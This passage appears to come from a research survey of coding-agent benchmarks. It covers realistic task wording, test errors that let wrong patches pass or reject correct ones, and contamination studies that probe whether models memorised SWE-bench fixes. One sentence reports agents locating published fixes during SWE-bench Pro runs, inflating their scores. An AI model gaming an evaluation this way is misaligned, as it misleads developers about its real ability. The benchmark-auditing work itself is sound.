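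*Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025) used patterns from real interactions to rewrite benchmark issues so that they resembled the messages developers send to coding assistants. Kim and colleagues point out that the rewrites changed several properties of the text at once, so a lower score could have come from missing information, the informal style or both.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort each sentence of a benchmark description by the kind of information it gave. They could then remove one kind at a time, or reword the text without removing anything. They did this for 381 tasks, about half of them bug fixes and half feature requests, and kept the repository and reference patch the same in every version of a task. They ran each of seven models three times on every version, using the same simple harness.

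Every model did worse with realistic requests. Scores fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with losses ranging from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which dropped from 53.9% to 45.9%. The average loss was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for feature requests (3.7 points).

Most of the loss on bug fixes came from leaving out what the program should do instead. In tests on four of the models, removing that information lowered scores by 8.0 points on average, while removing the reproduction steps, software versions and other details lowered them by only 1.8 points altogether. For feature requests, adding the reason for wanting the feature helped most. It raised scores by 3.4 points, though the effect was statistically significant for only one of the four models. Rewording a description in a casual style without removing information had no significant effect.

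A bug description alone often allows more than one sensible fix. In the earlier shop example, a user might report that the total is wrong for an order with a cancelled item. The agent could leave the item out of the total, or keep it and subtract a refund. The hidden tests accept only the behaviour that the developers chose, so part of the 6.4 points may reflect reasonable guesses that the tests rejected. In everyday use, the agent could ask which behaviour the user wants, or the user could correct it in the next message, but these tests allowed neither.

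The evidence that wording changes the ranking of models is weaker. MiMo V2.5 Pro went from 1.0 point behind Qwen3.7 Plus to 0.5 points ahead, a small shift given that a model's score typically varied by about a point between runs. Kim and colleagues also didn't test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may be better at working out what a user wants.

### Merging, testing, building and reviewing

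Developers also spend time on work that has no issue for a model to resolve, such as merging conflicting edits. Suppose one developer changes `order_total` to skip cancelled items while another adds a discount to the same line. Git can't combine the edits, so it marks the conflict and leaves both versions in the file. A person then has to write a line that skips cancelled items and applies the discount.

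Merge-Bench contains 7,938 merge conflicts from 1,439 repositories. For each conflict, the model sees the two conflicting versions, the original they came from, and up to 20 lines of code on either side of the conflict. It can resolve the conflict or leave it in place if it can't tell what the developers intended. An answer counts as correct if it matches what the developer committed, ignoring comments and spacing. Grading answers this way requires no tests, which is partly why Schesch and Ernst could include so many projects.

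The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the developer's code in 52.6% of cases and gave different code in 42.1%. Some of that different code was probably correct, so the true success rate is probably higher than 52.6%. But a wrong merge can be worse than no merge because a developer may not notice it. If every mismatch were an error, and an error did twice as much harm as a correct merge did good, all six models tested across the 11 languages would do more harm than good. Grok 4, which left 47% of the conflicts alone, would do the least net harm.

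Skill at merging also seems partly separate from general coding ability. Schesch and Ernst trained a small, 14-billion-parameter model on 3,424 Java conflicts. This raised its match rate on other Java conflicts from 13.4% to 58.9%, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51.2% for Claude Opus 4. The initial rate was low mainly because the model left most conflicts unresolved. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier and were given only the lines around the conflict. A current agent that can read the whole repository and run its tests might do much better. However, the benchmark also leaves out conflicts longer than 20 lines, which are likely to be harder.

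SWE-bench supplies the tests, and the model writes the fix. In two related benchmarks, SWT-Bench and TDD-Bench-Verified, the model writes the test instead. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) explains that the model gets the issue and the old code and has to write a fail-to-pass test.

*ReProAgent* (2026) describes a method called AssertFlip, in which the model first writes a test that passes on the faulty code. For the Django username bug, that test would check that Django accepts a name ending in a line break. The model then flips the check so that the test passes only if Django rejects the name. Because the first test already runs, it is easier to tell whether a later failure comes from the bug or from a mistake in the test.

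*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) cites a score of 84% on SWT-Bench Verified, which the company LogicStar reported for its own system. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) reports that adding information to the issue description significantly improved results. Both benchmarks take their issues from SWE-bench, so they measure an additional skill but on the same narrow selection of Python bugs. They don't cover writing tests for new features or maintaining old tests.

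Repairing a failed build is even further from what SWE-bench measures. A build is the automated process that installs a project's libraries, assembles the code and usually runs the tests. It can fail because a library has changed, a setting is wrong or two components no longer work together. A repair can be judged by whether the build then succeeds. SWE-bench discards any candidate that doesn't install and run, and its maintainers prepare a working environment for the rest, so a high score is no evidence that a model can repair a build. Deng and colleagues also exclude commits that change only build files or the settings for automated checks, even though their benchmark follows a project over a longer period.

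For code review, Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench from pull requests in which people had found a bug during the original review or after the merge. The agent gets the pull request and the repository as it stood at the time. It writes comments in order of importance, without being told that there is a bug. Three language models then judge whether any of the first five comments identifies the known bug.

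The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in 1,000 open-source tasks. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7% overall. These scores measure the share of known bugs found, with no penalty for false alarms. An agent that identified the bug in one comment and made mistaken complaints in its other four would get the same score as one that made only the correct comment, but developers might soon stop reading its reviews.

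### Reweighting a score for a different mix of work

If a model's success rate is known for each kind of task, one can estimate how it would do on a different mix. The expected success rate is

E = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … ,

where each w is the share of the work that is of a given kind and each p is the model's success rate on that kind. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved 59.4% of bug fixes and 48.3% of feature requests with the original wording. In Verified, leaving out refactorings, 90.6% of the tasks are bug fixes and 9.4% are feature requests. With those weights,

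E = 0.906 × 59.4% + 0.094 × 48.3% = 58.4%.

People ask coding agents for new features much more often than that. In the SWE-chat data, 85.5% of bug-fix requests and 91.1% of feature requests gave only the basic problem, and the combined figure was 88%. Those numbers fit together only if bug fixes are roughly half of the requests. With equal weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro's expected rate falls to 53.9%. Using its success rates with realistic wording as well lowers the figure to 46.0%. The same calculation for three other models gives:

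| Model | Verified's mix, original wording | Half bug fixes, original wording | Half bug fixes, realistic wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4% | 53.9% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55.0% | 49.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 53.8% | 50.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.7% | 42.0% | 36.7% |

The tasks in the first column also come from Pro, so that column does not predict these models' scores on Verified. Across the columns, changing the wording affects DeepSeek V4 Pro's score more than changing the mix does. The mix matters slightly more for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much better at bug fixes than at features. DeepSeek V4 Flash scores higher than Qwen3.7 Plus with Verified's mix and lower with equal weights, but both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

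Reweighting can't help with work that the benchmark leaves out. Suppose 30% of a team's work consists of merges, build repairs and other tasks for which nobody has measured DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even if the 46.0% figure is right for the other 70%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. One remedy is to choose tasks according to what developers do. Golnari, Liu and colleagues did this for code completion in *Beyond Accuracy*, with 1,800 tasks in six categories derived from records of developers' activity. Meta's REAP similarly builds tasks from production use of coding agents.

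The calculation also assumes that a model does equally well on a given kind of task inside and outside the benchmark. Yang and colleagues could check something close to this because they also tested review agents on 800 tasks from two large private repositories at one company, where performance was up to 25.5% lower. The different mix of bugs explained just 20% of the gap. Agents were much better at finding bugs that a reviewer could spot from the changed lines alone, which made up 46.1% of the bugs in the open-source tasks but only 22.8% of those in the company's code.

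## Errors in the tests that decide whether a patch passes

A benchmark score depends on tests that developers wrote for one change. The developers knew how that change worked, and a maintainer would also read the code before merging it, so the tests didn't have to catch every wrong solution or accept every correct one. The benchmark uses the same tests to grade many other patches. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI notes that such tests can be too strict because developers write them to check a specific change rather than every possible solution.

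Suppose the online shop's developer changes `order_total` to skip cancelled lines and adds this test:

```python
def test_total_skips_cancelled_lines():
    order = Order([
        OrderLine(Money(10, "USD"), 1),
        OrderLine(Money(5, "USD"), 1, cancelled=True),
    ])
    assert order_total(order) == Money(10, "USD")
```

A patch that stops adding at the first cancelled line is wrong, because it leaves out any lines after that one. The tests still accept it, which is called a false pass, because the cancelled line comes last in this order.

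A false fail is a correct patch that the tests reject. That would happen if the developer had moved the check into a new function called `active_lines` and the test file imported it. Any patch without a function of that name would then fail with an import error, even if it calculated every total correctly.

### How false passes and false fails change a score

Let r be a model's true success rate, the share of tasks for which it writes a correct patch. Let a be the false-pass rate, the share of its wrong patches that the tests accept, and b the false-fail rate, the share of its correct patches that the tests reject. Then

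observed score = r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and gets 60 right, and the tests accept 20% of wrong patches and reject 10% of correct ones. The tests then accept 54 of the 60 correct patches and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so the model scores 62%. That is close to its true rate of 60%, even though the tests misjudged 14 patches, because the 8 wrong patches they accepted nearly offset the 6 correct ones they rejected.

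With the same error rates, a weaker model that gets 40 tasks right scores 36 + 12 = 48%, so the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. When the error rates are the same for both models, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b, which is 0.7 here. The models stay in the same order as long as a and b add up to less than 1. With these tests, a perfect model would score 90%, and a model that never wrote a correct patch would score 20%.

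Test errors can change how models rank if the error rates differ between models. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 50, and the tests reject 10% of each model's correct patches. If the tests also accept 10% of A's wrong patches and 30% of B's, A scores 54 + 4 = 58% and B scores 45 + 15 = 60%, so B ranks first. This could happen if B often writes partial fixes that handle only the example in the issue. Different rates of rejecting correct patches can also change the ranking, for instance if one model is better at guessing the names that the hidden tests import.

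### Correct patches that fail

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required patches to match details of the developers' own solution. In 26, they checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. The other 7 had various problems.

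One of the overly strict tasks comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue is a request for Pylint's class-diagram tool, pyreverse, to read type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value to expect). The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A model can therefore make pyreverse read type hints correctly and still fail. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude such tasks from SWE-bench, but this one got through, and it also got through the three-person review for Verified.

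One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has tests for fixes that the task description doesn't mention. The task concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves xⁿ = a mod p, where "mod p" means that only the remainder after dividing by p matters. According to the description, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The original pull request also fixed two other issues, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the described fix but failed the tests for the other two.

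The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500 in Verified. This is a minimum, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The flaw rate is probably lower among those than the 59.4% found in the audit, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, and such tasks are more likely to be flawed. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that estimating the rate for the whole benchmark would require a representative sample.

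The 16.4% is not the false-fail rate b either, because a flawed task may still accept some correct patches. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could pass more than 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 97.0%, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have guessed the missing details from the project's conventions or learned them in training, as OpenAI suspects some earlier models did. In either case, b depends on the model as well as the tests.

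OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in July 2026 it published an audit of that benchmark too. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the repository then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. They judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

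The audit found four main kinds of flaw:

- tests that require details the description doesn't specify
- descriptions that leave out requirements the hidden tests enforce
- tests that check too little of the requested feature, so that incomplete patches can pass
- descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests

Only the third kind produces false passes, while the others tend to produce false fails. Overly strict tests remained a problem even though people had added requirements and expected names to Pro's descriptions. Engineers and agents disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers judged to be the main flaw in 9.4% of all the public tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so there may be more broken tasks than either group found.

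### Finding wrong patches with stronger tests

Work on false passes began with simpler benchmarks. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, which adds tests to HumanEval. For each problem, ChatGPT suggests about 30 inputs, and a program alters them slightly to produce about 1,000 more. EvalPlus then runs the model's code and a correct solution on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The expanded HumanEval has about 80 times as many tests as the original, an average of 764 per problem.

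On the new tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, now scored higher. The original tests had wrongly passed a ChatGPT function that was supposed to return the elements two lists share, in sorted order. The function sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order.

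Comparing outputs this way only works if the reference solution is right and the inputs are valid. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected December 31, so they rewrote and tested all of them. For 83 problems, they also wrote rules for which inputs to allow. Otherwise, a function meant only for positive numbers could fail because of how it handled a negative one.

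Strengthening tests is harder for a repository, where new tests have to work with the project's other code and the intended behaviour is often less clear. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to find suitable places in a project's test files and write tests there. The researchers ran these tests on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had already passed. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the tests and patches by hand.

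One task was to make Seaborn, a charting library, fit a curve to data with missing values. In the original test, the horizontal and vertical values were missing at the same points. One agent's patch removed missing values from the horizontal and vertical lists separately and stopped with an error if their lengths then differed. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one in which only a horizontal value was missing.

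UTBoost found weak tests in 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On those 26, the paper's new tests rejected 92 of 584 passing patches, or 15.7%. The paper also found faults in the program that reads SWE-bench's test results. For example, when the output for one Django test ran over two lines, the program read the test's description as its name. Correcting such faults exposed 79 wrong patches in Verified. Together, the new tests and the corrected program exposed 169 wrong patches and changed the rankings of 11 of the 45 agents. The leader, Amazon Q Developer, fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with devlo, which had been 0.8 points behind.

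Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found many more suspected false passes. Their method has two stages:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests based on the issue, the reference patch and the original tests. It then revises any that depend too closely on the reference patch, such as a test for the exact wording of an error message. A program identifies lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and GPT-5 adds tests for those that the existing tests haven't run.
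2. GPT-5 makes altered versions of the reference patch that still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each version behaves like the reference patch. GPT-5 adds tests to reject versions that behave differently and loosens tests that reject equivalent ones.

The researchers applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 entries on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The top entry, which combined an agent called TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. All 30 entries changed position, two of them by 11 places. Their original scores were within 8.4 points of each other, so fairly small differences in the number of rejected patches could change their ranks substantially. In a separate comparison of 29 models using the same simple harness,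 with original scores from 8.0% to 74.4%, no model moved more than three places.

Tests for harder tasks were no better. In SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed. In 97 of them (65%), the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests. That share is far higher than the 4.1% to 9.4% of Pro tasks for which OpenAI's reviews found weak tests to be the main flaw. But the figures measure different things, because SWE-ABS counts a task if even one patch is rejected, and its sample left out tasks that no agent had passed.

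### Whether the stronger tests are right

Running additional tests on a fixed set of patches can remove false passes, but correct patches that the original tests rejected still fail. The added tests can also reject correct patches that had passed. In one SWE-ABS example, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display certain raw data. The reference patch displays the data safely and shortens it to 42 characters. The issue doesn't require that limit, but one of the new tests rejected any longer output.

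Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found problems of this kind in 53. They corrected those tests before calculating the results above. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683 (15.2%) and the average drop in score from 14.6 points to 11.2. Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-fail rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues object that this is the share of tasks with faulty new tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

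Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one Django task, the patch has to pass a database password to another program as text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches don't, and they fail a new test that uses a number as the password. Whether they are wrong depends on whether Django should accept numeric passwords, which the SWE-ABS paper's summary of the issue doesn't cover.

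*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django task that changes how the function `escape` formats text. Another function, `urlize`, reverses that formatting before it processes web addresses, so it needs to change too. TRAE's patch changed only `escape`, but it passed because the original test didn't check `urlize`.

That example comes from PROBE, a method that also looks for altered versions of the reference patch that pass the original tests. It found at least one in 385 of the 500 Verified tasks (77%). GPT-5-mini then wrote tests that the reference patch passes and an altered version fails. To check that these tests weren't too strict, Li and colleagues ran them on copies of the reference patch with different variable names or code structure but the same behaviour. They also had a language model look for tests that depended on details of the reference patch. These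 checks removed 23% of the tests, leaving 1,014 for 211 tasks.

PROBE lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points, or 6.6 on average. Two of the researchers examined 66 of the 329 rejected patches and found only one doubtful rejection. They also ran UTBoost on the same patches, this time with GPT-5-mini writing the tests. UTBoost rejected 129, but PROBE had rejected only 14 of those. With so little overlap, each method probably misses many wrong patches.

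Seven entries have the same original score in the PROBE and SWE-ABS papers.

| Entry | Original tests | With PROBE | With SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM + Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |
| TRAE | 75.2% | 66.2% | 58.0% |
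| Harness AI | 74.8% | 67.8% | 60.4% |

The two methods lower scores by different amounts, but they put the entries in the same new order, apart from TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code. Under both, Rovo Dev falls below ACoder and TRAE falls below Harness AI. This suggests that false passes had helped some agents more than others. But both methods rely on the same reference patches, so they could also share a bias against solutions that differ from those patches.

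PROBE's smaller reductions have better support because the researchers checked a sample of rejected patches for mistakes. Yu and colleagues sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, finding 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes, but they don't report how many might have been correct. Most of the drop in their study came from GPT-5's initial tests, which lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points. Unlike PROBE's tests, these didn't have to catch a known wrong version of the patch.

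An earlier study, PatchDiff, shows how hard these judgments can be. According to Wu and colleagues, it compared 877 passing patches from three systems with the reference patches, and automatically generated tests found suspicious differences in 260. The researchers examined 77 of those and judged 22 to be wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. The clearest evidence came from running all of the projects' own tests, not just the files that SWE-bench uses. This exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8% of the 877.

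### From rejected patches to a false-pass rate

The 19.78% from SWE-ABS is the share of passing patches that are wrong, while *a* in the error formula is the share of wrong patches that pass. For TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, if the 62.2% score under the stronger tests is the true success rate and no correct patches failed, then wrong patches that passed make up 78.8% − 62.2% = 16.6% of all tasks. That is 21% of the passing patches but 44% of the wrong ones, since the agent got 37.8% of the tasks wrong. Using PROBE's score of 72.4% instead gives *a* = 23%.

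The same method gives a rough false-pass rate for some of the models that used the simple harness in the SWE-ABS study.

| Model | Original score | Score with SWE-ABS | Passing patches rejected | Implied false-pass rate (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.8% | 45.8% | 29% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano | 34.8% | 22.8% | 34% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
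| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% | 3% |

On these figures, a stronger model's wrong patches are much more likely to pass than a weaker model's. This is probably because they are close to correct, while weaker models make mistakes that almost any test would catch. Errors in the original tests would then widen the score gap between strong and weak models. Claude Opus 4.5 leads Llama 4 Scout by 66.4 points with the original tests and by 52.4 with the stronger ones.

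Another possible explanation is that the new tests also reject a fairly constant share of correct patches. That would explain why the share of passing patches rejected doesn't vary much between models. Telling these explanations apart would require people to check rejected patches from both strong and weak models.

### Why estimates of flawed tasks differ

Published estimates of the share of flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified range from about 5% to more than 50%, partly because they count different flaws.

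| Source | Estimate | What counts as a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 5–10% | Unclear descriptions or overly strict tests |
| OpenAI | At least 16.4% | Tests or descriptions that make a task extremely difficult or impossible |
| Yu and colleagues (UTBoost) | 5.2% | Tests too weak to catch a wrong patch |
| Yu and colleagues (SWE-ABS) | 50.2% | New tests reject at least one passing patch |

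For their June 2025 estimate, Brand and Denain of Epoch AI examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, and judged 14 (35%) to be flawed. At that rate, flawed tasks among the 85 would make up about 6% of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two of the five had solved raises the figure to about 10%. Brand and Denain didn't count false passes, though they noted that these could inflate scores.

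OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it looked at more tasks. If 35% of its 138 tasks were flawed, that would be about 48, or 9.7% of the benchmark, close to Brand and Denain's upper estimate. The rest of the difference arises because OpenAI found 59.4% flawed. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the gap between 35% and 59.4%, even though 40 tasks is a small sample.

The two groups' review methods may explain more of the difference. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each task and another team confirm any problem they reported, which gave it more chances to find flaws. Brand and Denain deliberately used a strict standard, so they don't seem to have been more lenient. They counted one task as flawed because its issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also checked negative minutes.

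The UTBoost and SWE-ABS figures also depend on which patches the researchers had. Both methods count a task as flawed only when a new test exposes a wrong patch that some agent submitted, so the count grows with the number of agents and new tests. The original tests for a task that SWE-ABS counts may still give the right result for most patches.

Given these uncertainties, the true success rate of TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code could be anywhere from 62.2% to 88.8%, compared with a published score of 78.8%. The true rate is 62.2% if every SWE-ABS rejection is right and no correct patch failed the original tests. It is 88.8% if PROBE's 72.4% is right instead and the agent also wrote correct patches for all 82 of OpenAI's flawed tasks, but those patches failed the tests.

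## Remembered answers and training aimed at the benchmark

Training can prepare a model for a particular benchmark, most directly when the training data includes the benchmark's tasks or solutions (contamination). Developers may also train a model on thousands of other tasks in the same format, so that it improves more at that type of task than at other programming work.

Remembered answers and narrow training affect a forecast differently. A model that remembers the fix for the Django username bug can change the text pattern without investigating, but that memory doesn't help with a bug reported yesterday. Training on thousands of reported bugs would probably help with yesterday's bug, but it might not make the model any better at finishing a half-written function or merging two people's edits. New tasks can therefore reveal contamination, but detecting overly narrow training requires testing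 the model on other kinds of work.

### Evidence that models remember benchmark tasks

OpenAI first saw signs of contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a new Django option called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django may have added `edit_only` around version 4.1.

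OpenAI then built an automated probe and ran it on GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each Verified task, GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, reference patch and tests, then questioned the other models over 15 turns, adapting its approach to their answers. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI staff reviewed the examples the company published.

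The username bug is one of those examples. Given only the task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the new text pattern and the exact line numbers. The other two models also reproduced the code changes for some tasks, so all three were probably trained on at least part of the benchmark.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence. The probe also shows what a model can recall under persistent questioning, which may be more than it uses when fixing a bug. On SWE-bench Pro, the same probe found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch.

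Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, compared how models do on benchmark issues and on similar issues from elsewhere. They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024 and 2025 only the text of an issue and the name of the project, and asked which file needed to change. The models named a correct file for 60–76% of Verified tasks without seeing the repository. OpenAI's o3 did best:

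| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues that don't mention a file path or import |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same 12 projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

A model that knows Django well could name the right file without remembering the fix, because it could work out where Django keeps its username rules. That knowledge should also help with newer Django issues, but o3 did 17 points worse on newer issues from the 12 SWE-bench projects than on Verified. It did only slightly better on those newer issues than on issues from projects outside SWE-bench, such as NumPy and pandas. This suggests that o3 remembered particular issues, and that general knowledge of the 12 projects helped it less.

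Some of the gap probably has other causes. The reviewers who selected tasks for Verified removed vague issues, which makes the right file easier to guess. The projects may also have moved code to different files since the models were trained.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could recall the code itself. They showed eight of the models the lines just before each place the reference patch changed, without the issue, and asked them to continue. The models exactly reproduced at least one changed block in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude Opus 4) of Verified tasks. These figures include some lucky guesses, because a one-line change can be fairly predictable. The researchers didn't run this test on newer issues for comparison.

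They did make that comparison in another test, where models had to rewrite whole functions that the fix had changed. About 35% of the five-token sequences in Claude Opus 4's functions matched the reference code for Verified, compared with 18% for newer issues from the same projects. For o3-mini the figures were 3.6% and 2.1%, so some models recall much more than others. Familiarity doesn't always help, since the models in the class-level study did about equally well on classes they could have seen in training and on newer ones.

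### How much memory can add to a score

Remembering a fix only raises a model's score if the model would otherwise have failed the task. If a model remembers the fixes for a share m of the tasks, and would have solved a share p of those anyway, memory adds at most

m(1 − p)

to its score. Suppose Claude Opus 4 remembered a working fix for all 31.6% of the tasks where it reproduced a changed block, and would have solved 70% of those tasks without it. Memory would then add 0.316 × 0.3, or about 9.5 points. If it would have solved 95% of them anyway, memory would add only 1.6 points. Contamination should therefore matter less as models improve. The exception is tasks whose flawed tests reward prior knowledge, where p stays low even for a very good model.

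Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, found a decline of this kind. They estimated which fixes a model had seen in training and recalculated its score without those tasks. Their method has two steps:

1. They give the model the start of distinctive pieces of a project's code and count how often it completes them exactly. Many exact matches suggest that the project was in the training data.
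2. They check whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff, because training sets usually include a recent copy of each project.

They tried the method on three open models with known training data, where it wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the unseen tasks.

Removing the flagged tasks lowered the scores of the top ten submissions by more than 20% on medium-difficulty tasks, those rated in Verified as taking one to four hours. The loss, measured relative to the original score, shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. A 5% loss would turn a score of 70% into 66.5%.

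These estimates are rough. Verified has only 42 tasks rated one to four hours, and fewer remain after the filtering. Developers later replaced the fixes for many of the remaining tasks, so these tasks may involve code that is unusually hard to get right. If so, some of the loss comes from difficulty rather than contamination.

According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.7's SWE-bench results for signs of memorisation and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark that includes refactoring tasks from merged pull requests, also compared agents' passing patches with its reference patches and found no sign of word-for-word copying. But Wu and colleagues point out that a model can remember how a fix works and write it differently.

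A published solution can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't memorized it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents found published fixes during SWE-bench Pro runs and scored lower once they could no longer access them.

Contamination can also distort comparisons between ways of using a model. Kadam tested techniques meant to make generated code more readable, efficient or secure. Almost all of the techniques lowered scores on HumanEval+, which is HumanEval with extra tests, for the two models that started with the most correct code. In one case the score fell by 9.94 points. On programming contests held after the models' training cutoffs, none of the techniques clearly changed correctness. A team that looked only at HumanEval+ could wrongly conclude that these techniques break working code.

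### Disguising the repository

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the benchmark's tasks but disguised the code. In an initial recall test, experts revealed each Verified issue to a model piece by piece and looked for details it couldn't have got from the text. For every model tested, more than 65% of tasks showed evidence of contamination, though this includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function, which it might have worked out. Models recalled details of the patch or tests for more than 18% of tasks.

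Their system, SchrodingerRepo, then makes four changes to each task:

1. It rewords the issue without changing what it asks for.
2. It renames the project's own files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation program lets the agent work with the new names while its commands run on the original code.
3. It reorders the functions and classes in the files that the reference patch edits.
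4. It rewrites the code around the bug so that it behaves the same way but looks different.

After reordering or rewriting code, the researchers ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked. They made three disguised versions of each task, ran the models on all of them in the same simple harness, and averaged the results.

| Model | Original tasks | New names only | All four changes | Loss from all four |
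|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

The Gemini result isn't directly comparable with the others, because it covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of contamination. For the other three models, renaming caused most or all of the drop in score. Rewording the issue had no effect on the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 2 points.

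The disguise also made the agents take more steps. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 100 steps per task, up from 46, and used over 80% of the extra steps to find and examine code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

The new names could have caused these losses by making the code harder to understand, even if the model had never seen the original. A reader can guess that a `QuerySet` holds the results of a database query, but can't guess that from the name `LedgerSuite`. If that were the whole explanation, the disguise should also lower scores on code the model had never seen.

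To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds recent issues, all dating from after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise, although it took 8% more steps with it. This suggests that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder to solve in general, and that much of the 11.2-point loss on Verified came from the code no longer being familiar.

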